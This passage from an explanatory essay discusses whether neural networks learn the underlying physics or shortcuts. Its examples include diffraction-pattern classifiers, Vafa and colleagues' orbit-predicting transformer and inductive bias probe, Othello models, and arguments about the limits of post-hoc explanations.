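where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. If λ is 1 and n is 1, layers 2.5 apart produce a peak at 11.5°, and layers 2 apart produce one at 14.5°. Alpha and beta crystals have different spacings, so their peaks are in different places. The pattern of a mixture is a weighted sum of the patterns of its parts, as Schuetzke, Benedix and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing deep-learning training for phase identification in powder X-ray diffractograms*, explain. A sound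 method would therefore compare the strengths of the two sets of peaks.

Two networks were fine-tuned on only 250 experimental diffraction patterns from the alloy Ti–6Al–4V. (An earlier network for the same alloy, in *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V*, trained on 3,008.) Before fine-tuning, the first had trained on photographs from ImageNet, and the second had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The two did about equally well in ordinary tests, but attention maps and robustness tests showed that the first used background textures and pixel noise, while the second used the Bragg reflections.

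Radar Digital gives neither the accuracies nor the details of the robustness tests, so it is hard to judge how badly the first network would do on patterns from another laboratory. It also doesn't explain why noise predicted the answer. The background may have changed along with the alloy. The earlier network's patterns came from videos of the metal during heat treatment, where anything that drifts over time, such as the brightness of the background, will correlate with the amount of beta. If the 250 patterns came from similar recordings, a test set drawn from them would contain the same correlation.

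Simulation probably helped because researchers control everything in a simulated pattern. If the simulated noise is unrelated to the crystal forms, only the peaks can predict the answer, and a network that has learned to use them should be less likely to pick up other features from 250 real examples. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had already used a simulator for this alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*.

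### Accurate orbits

A diffraction pattern contains a genuine feature that a network can use or ignore. With planetary orbits, the question is whether a model has learned a law that doesn't appear in its data at all. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

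where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers tides and falling objects, about which the ellipses say nothing.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict the next position in each sequence of planet positions. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins.

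The model predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

A small dataset is usually consistent with many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them over others. Simplicity bias is one example. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model which had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to settle on rules that depend on the Newtonian state, meaning the positions, velocities and masses that determine what happens next. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has five steps:

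1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the number to predict is a different weighted sum of the quantities in the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how far apart the predictions are on average.
5. Compare these distances with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

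The probe doesn't mark any single prediction as right or wrong, because 100 examples leave many rules open. It checks whether the model treats two inputs as alike when the oracle does. If x and x′ are two inputs and m_D is the copy trained on dataset D, one way to write the distance is

distance(x, x′) = average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

Suppose that two planets in different solar systems are in nearly the same state, and that three of the datasets lead to these predictions:

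| Dataset | Oracle, planet 1 | Oracle, planet 2 | Model, planet 1 | Model, planet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The oracle's distance is 0.01 and the model's is about 1.97, so the model is extrapolating from something other than the state. The real transformer also did poorly, often making different predictions for orbits in very similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

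### Five laws of gravitation

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict force itself. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies:

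| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law. No formula contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. An oracle with access to the true state produced the correct law on all five samples, so the training examples and the search were good enough to find it.

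The results suggest that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law or any other simple law. Vafa and colleagues go somewhat beyond this evidence when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and a search for short formulas can return a different one each time when none fits the numbers well.

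The result did not depend on the planets being much lighter than the sun. For a transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the search returned m₁ / e^r, which is still wrong but does fall with distance. Three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly did badly when given an orbit and ten of its force values and asked to predict the rest. The prompt didn't tell them that the values were forces, and all three models are now old.

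### What an Othello model keeps of the board

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where it gives two scores. The first measures whether a model treats sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board, and the second measures whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different boards. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on millions of games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An identical network with no training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

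The trained model seems to have kept enough of the board to predict which moves were legal. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the two boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. This is a good method for predicting legal moves, and it becomes a problem only when someone wants to use the model for another task.

Even then, the problem may be smaller than the probe scores suggest, because a model with a poor score can still have learned something useful about the board. When the researchers trained both networks to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the one already trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, even though the first had worse probe scores. Across all the models tested, however, better probe scores did go with better results on such tasks.

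### From ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit model's failure partly to its 7,000 bins. The model starts with no information about which bins are adjacent and has to learn this from the data. The direction in its token representations that best matched the true coordinate had an R² of only 0.86. Plotted along such directions, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clumps. Without an accurate position, the model can't compute the planet's distance from the sun or the force on it.

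This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model predicted positions almost perfectly, so some part of it must have handled them well, and Liu and colleagues accept that it could in principle have stored the map in a form their method would miss.

They trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. The new models predicted orbits more accurately than comparable ones with bins. To see what they had learned, the researchers used linear probes, which try to read a quantity from a model's activations as a weighted sum. The answer depended on how many past positions the model could use:

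| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the model represented the ellipse, as Kepler would have. With only two positions, it represented the force. The reason is that over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

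A planet that moves from 10 to 12 along a line in one time step would reach 14 in the next if nothing pulled on it. If gravity pulls it back by 0.5 during that step, it reaches 13.5. The position without gravity is easy to compute from the two earlier positions, so the model only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

The models with longer histories were more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Shortening the history therefore brought the model closer to Newtonian mechanics but made its predictions less accurate. Fitting an ellipse is a sound way to predict the orbit of a planet around a single sun, just as rotation is a sound way to add, but it would fail if another large body disturbed the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that models based on force would work better in situations unlike their training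 data.

Their task was also easier than the original one. Every orbit in their data had a sun of the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position, and the models never had to learn how the force varies with the sun's mass. A linear probe also shows only that the force can be read from the activations. The model may not use it, as with the hospital signatures in pathology models.

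### Does fine-tuning destroy the physics?

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inductive bias probe has a different weakness, because it fine-tunes the model and so changes its weights. If the fine-tuned model fails to predict forces, the original may never have represented them, or the fine-tuning may have overwritten them.

Their alternative leaves the model unchanged and trains only a linear readout,

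ŝ(t+1) = W h(t) + b

where h(t) is the model's internal activation at time t and ŝ(t+1) is an estimate of some physical quantity, such as force, at the next step. The same W and b have to work at every moment of every orbit, which limits how much physics the readout could learn by itself. Symbolic regression then turns the readout's estimates into a formula, and the researchers test it on systems outside the range of the training data.

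They report that this method recovers the inverse-square pattern of Newton's law, with correlations above 0.90 in their tests, while methods that adapt the model can reduce the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment of Vafa and colleagues, fine-tuning greatly changed the representations in the model's deeper layers. The fine-tuned model had discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass, which would help explain why three of the five formulas contain a mass but no distance.

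Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. In a supernova simulation, the original models predicted the explosion badly, but after fine-tuning they produced apparently good estimates of the gas's energy. They had presumably learned to make these estimates during fine-tuning.

Vafa and colleagues can reasonably answer the objection by saying that they set out to measure adaptation. They define a foundation model as something that takes in a dataset and returns a prediction rule, since people mostly use such models by adapting them to new tasks. A scientist who plans to fine-tune an orbit model needs to know that it will fail to represent distance once fine-tuned, whatever it represented beforehand.

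The two results are therefore compatible. The original transformer could represent something close to the force and still not use it when learning a new task. Neither method directly tests whether the model uses force to predict an orbit. Researchers could test this by changing the activations along the direction that represents force and checking whether the predicted next position changes as it should under Newton's law. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar test when they inserted a helix into a language model to study how it adds.

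### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Suppose that researchers did all this, and ended up with a perfectly accurate model of orbits and a faithful explanation of how it works. Would they then know how planets move? Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that they would not, at least not from those two things alone. They describe a chain,

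phenomenon ← model ← explanation

in which each item approximates the one to its left. A test of reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world. A test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Scientists who use a model to make discoveries want something else, a justified claim about the structure of the phenomenon, meaning its causes and mechanisms. Neither test takes that structure as an input, so making the tests stricter doesn't help.

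Suppose one orbit model fits ellipses, another computes forces, and both predict orbits perfectly. The models are equally reliable, but a faithful explanation would describe ellipses for the first and forces for the second. A scientist who had only the first model could confirm that it is reliable and that its explanation is faithful, and still be wrong to conclude that planets move as they do because something fits them to an ellipse.

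The same reasoning applies to some shortcuts. As with the COVID-19 detectors, a spurious feature such as the patient's position may keep working at new hospitals. Oh and Jin consider the case where position matches the diagnosis in every population anyone could test. A model that used the position and a model that used the lungs would then get the same test results. To tell them apart, researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and by assumption no population they could test includes one. They would have to edit an image to create such a case, or find a ward that positions everybody the same way. Either requires knowledge about the disease or the hospital that isn't in the model.

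Oh and Jin deny that the chain by itself can establish that the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works. They accept a weaker conclusion, that the explanation shows how the phenomenon might work and so gives scientists a hypothesis to investigate, but only with outside support. Without that support, scientists cannot tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the training data.

One reply comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody knows why the process works. If a model has predicted thousands of orbits correctly, people are justified in believing its next prediction. Oh and Jin agree, but say that this record justifies the prediction and not a claim about mechanism. This seems right. Kepler's ellipses gave astronomers excellent reason to expect Mars in a certain place but no reason to expect the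 tides, because the ellipses don't describe gravity, which explains both.

The outside support can be an established theory, evidence from similar systems whose structure is already known, a proposed mechanism that other research supports, or an intervention on the phenomenon itself. Intervening on the model is not a substitute, because ablating a representation of force can show that the model depends on it but not what planets respond to. Checks for shortcuts already use outside evidence when they compare an explanation with expert knowledge. In the diffraction study, the maps showed that one network used the background, and crystal physics showed that the background was the wrong place to look.

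Another reply is that researchers could build the right structure into the model, so that a faithful explanation of the model would also describe the world. Oh and Jin answer that this structure would come from the researchers' assumptions rather than from explaining the model. That is only partly true of the transformer limited to two past positions. Liu and colleagues chose the limit because they knew that Newton's laws need only two, so they supplied that part of the physics. But they did not build in how gravity weakens with distance, which the model learned from the orbits. A constrained model can therefore contain more physics than researchers put into it. The law was easy to recognise here because Newton had already found it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, for an unknown law, researchers using linear probes would not know which quantity to look for.
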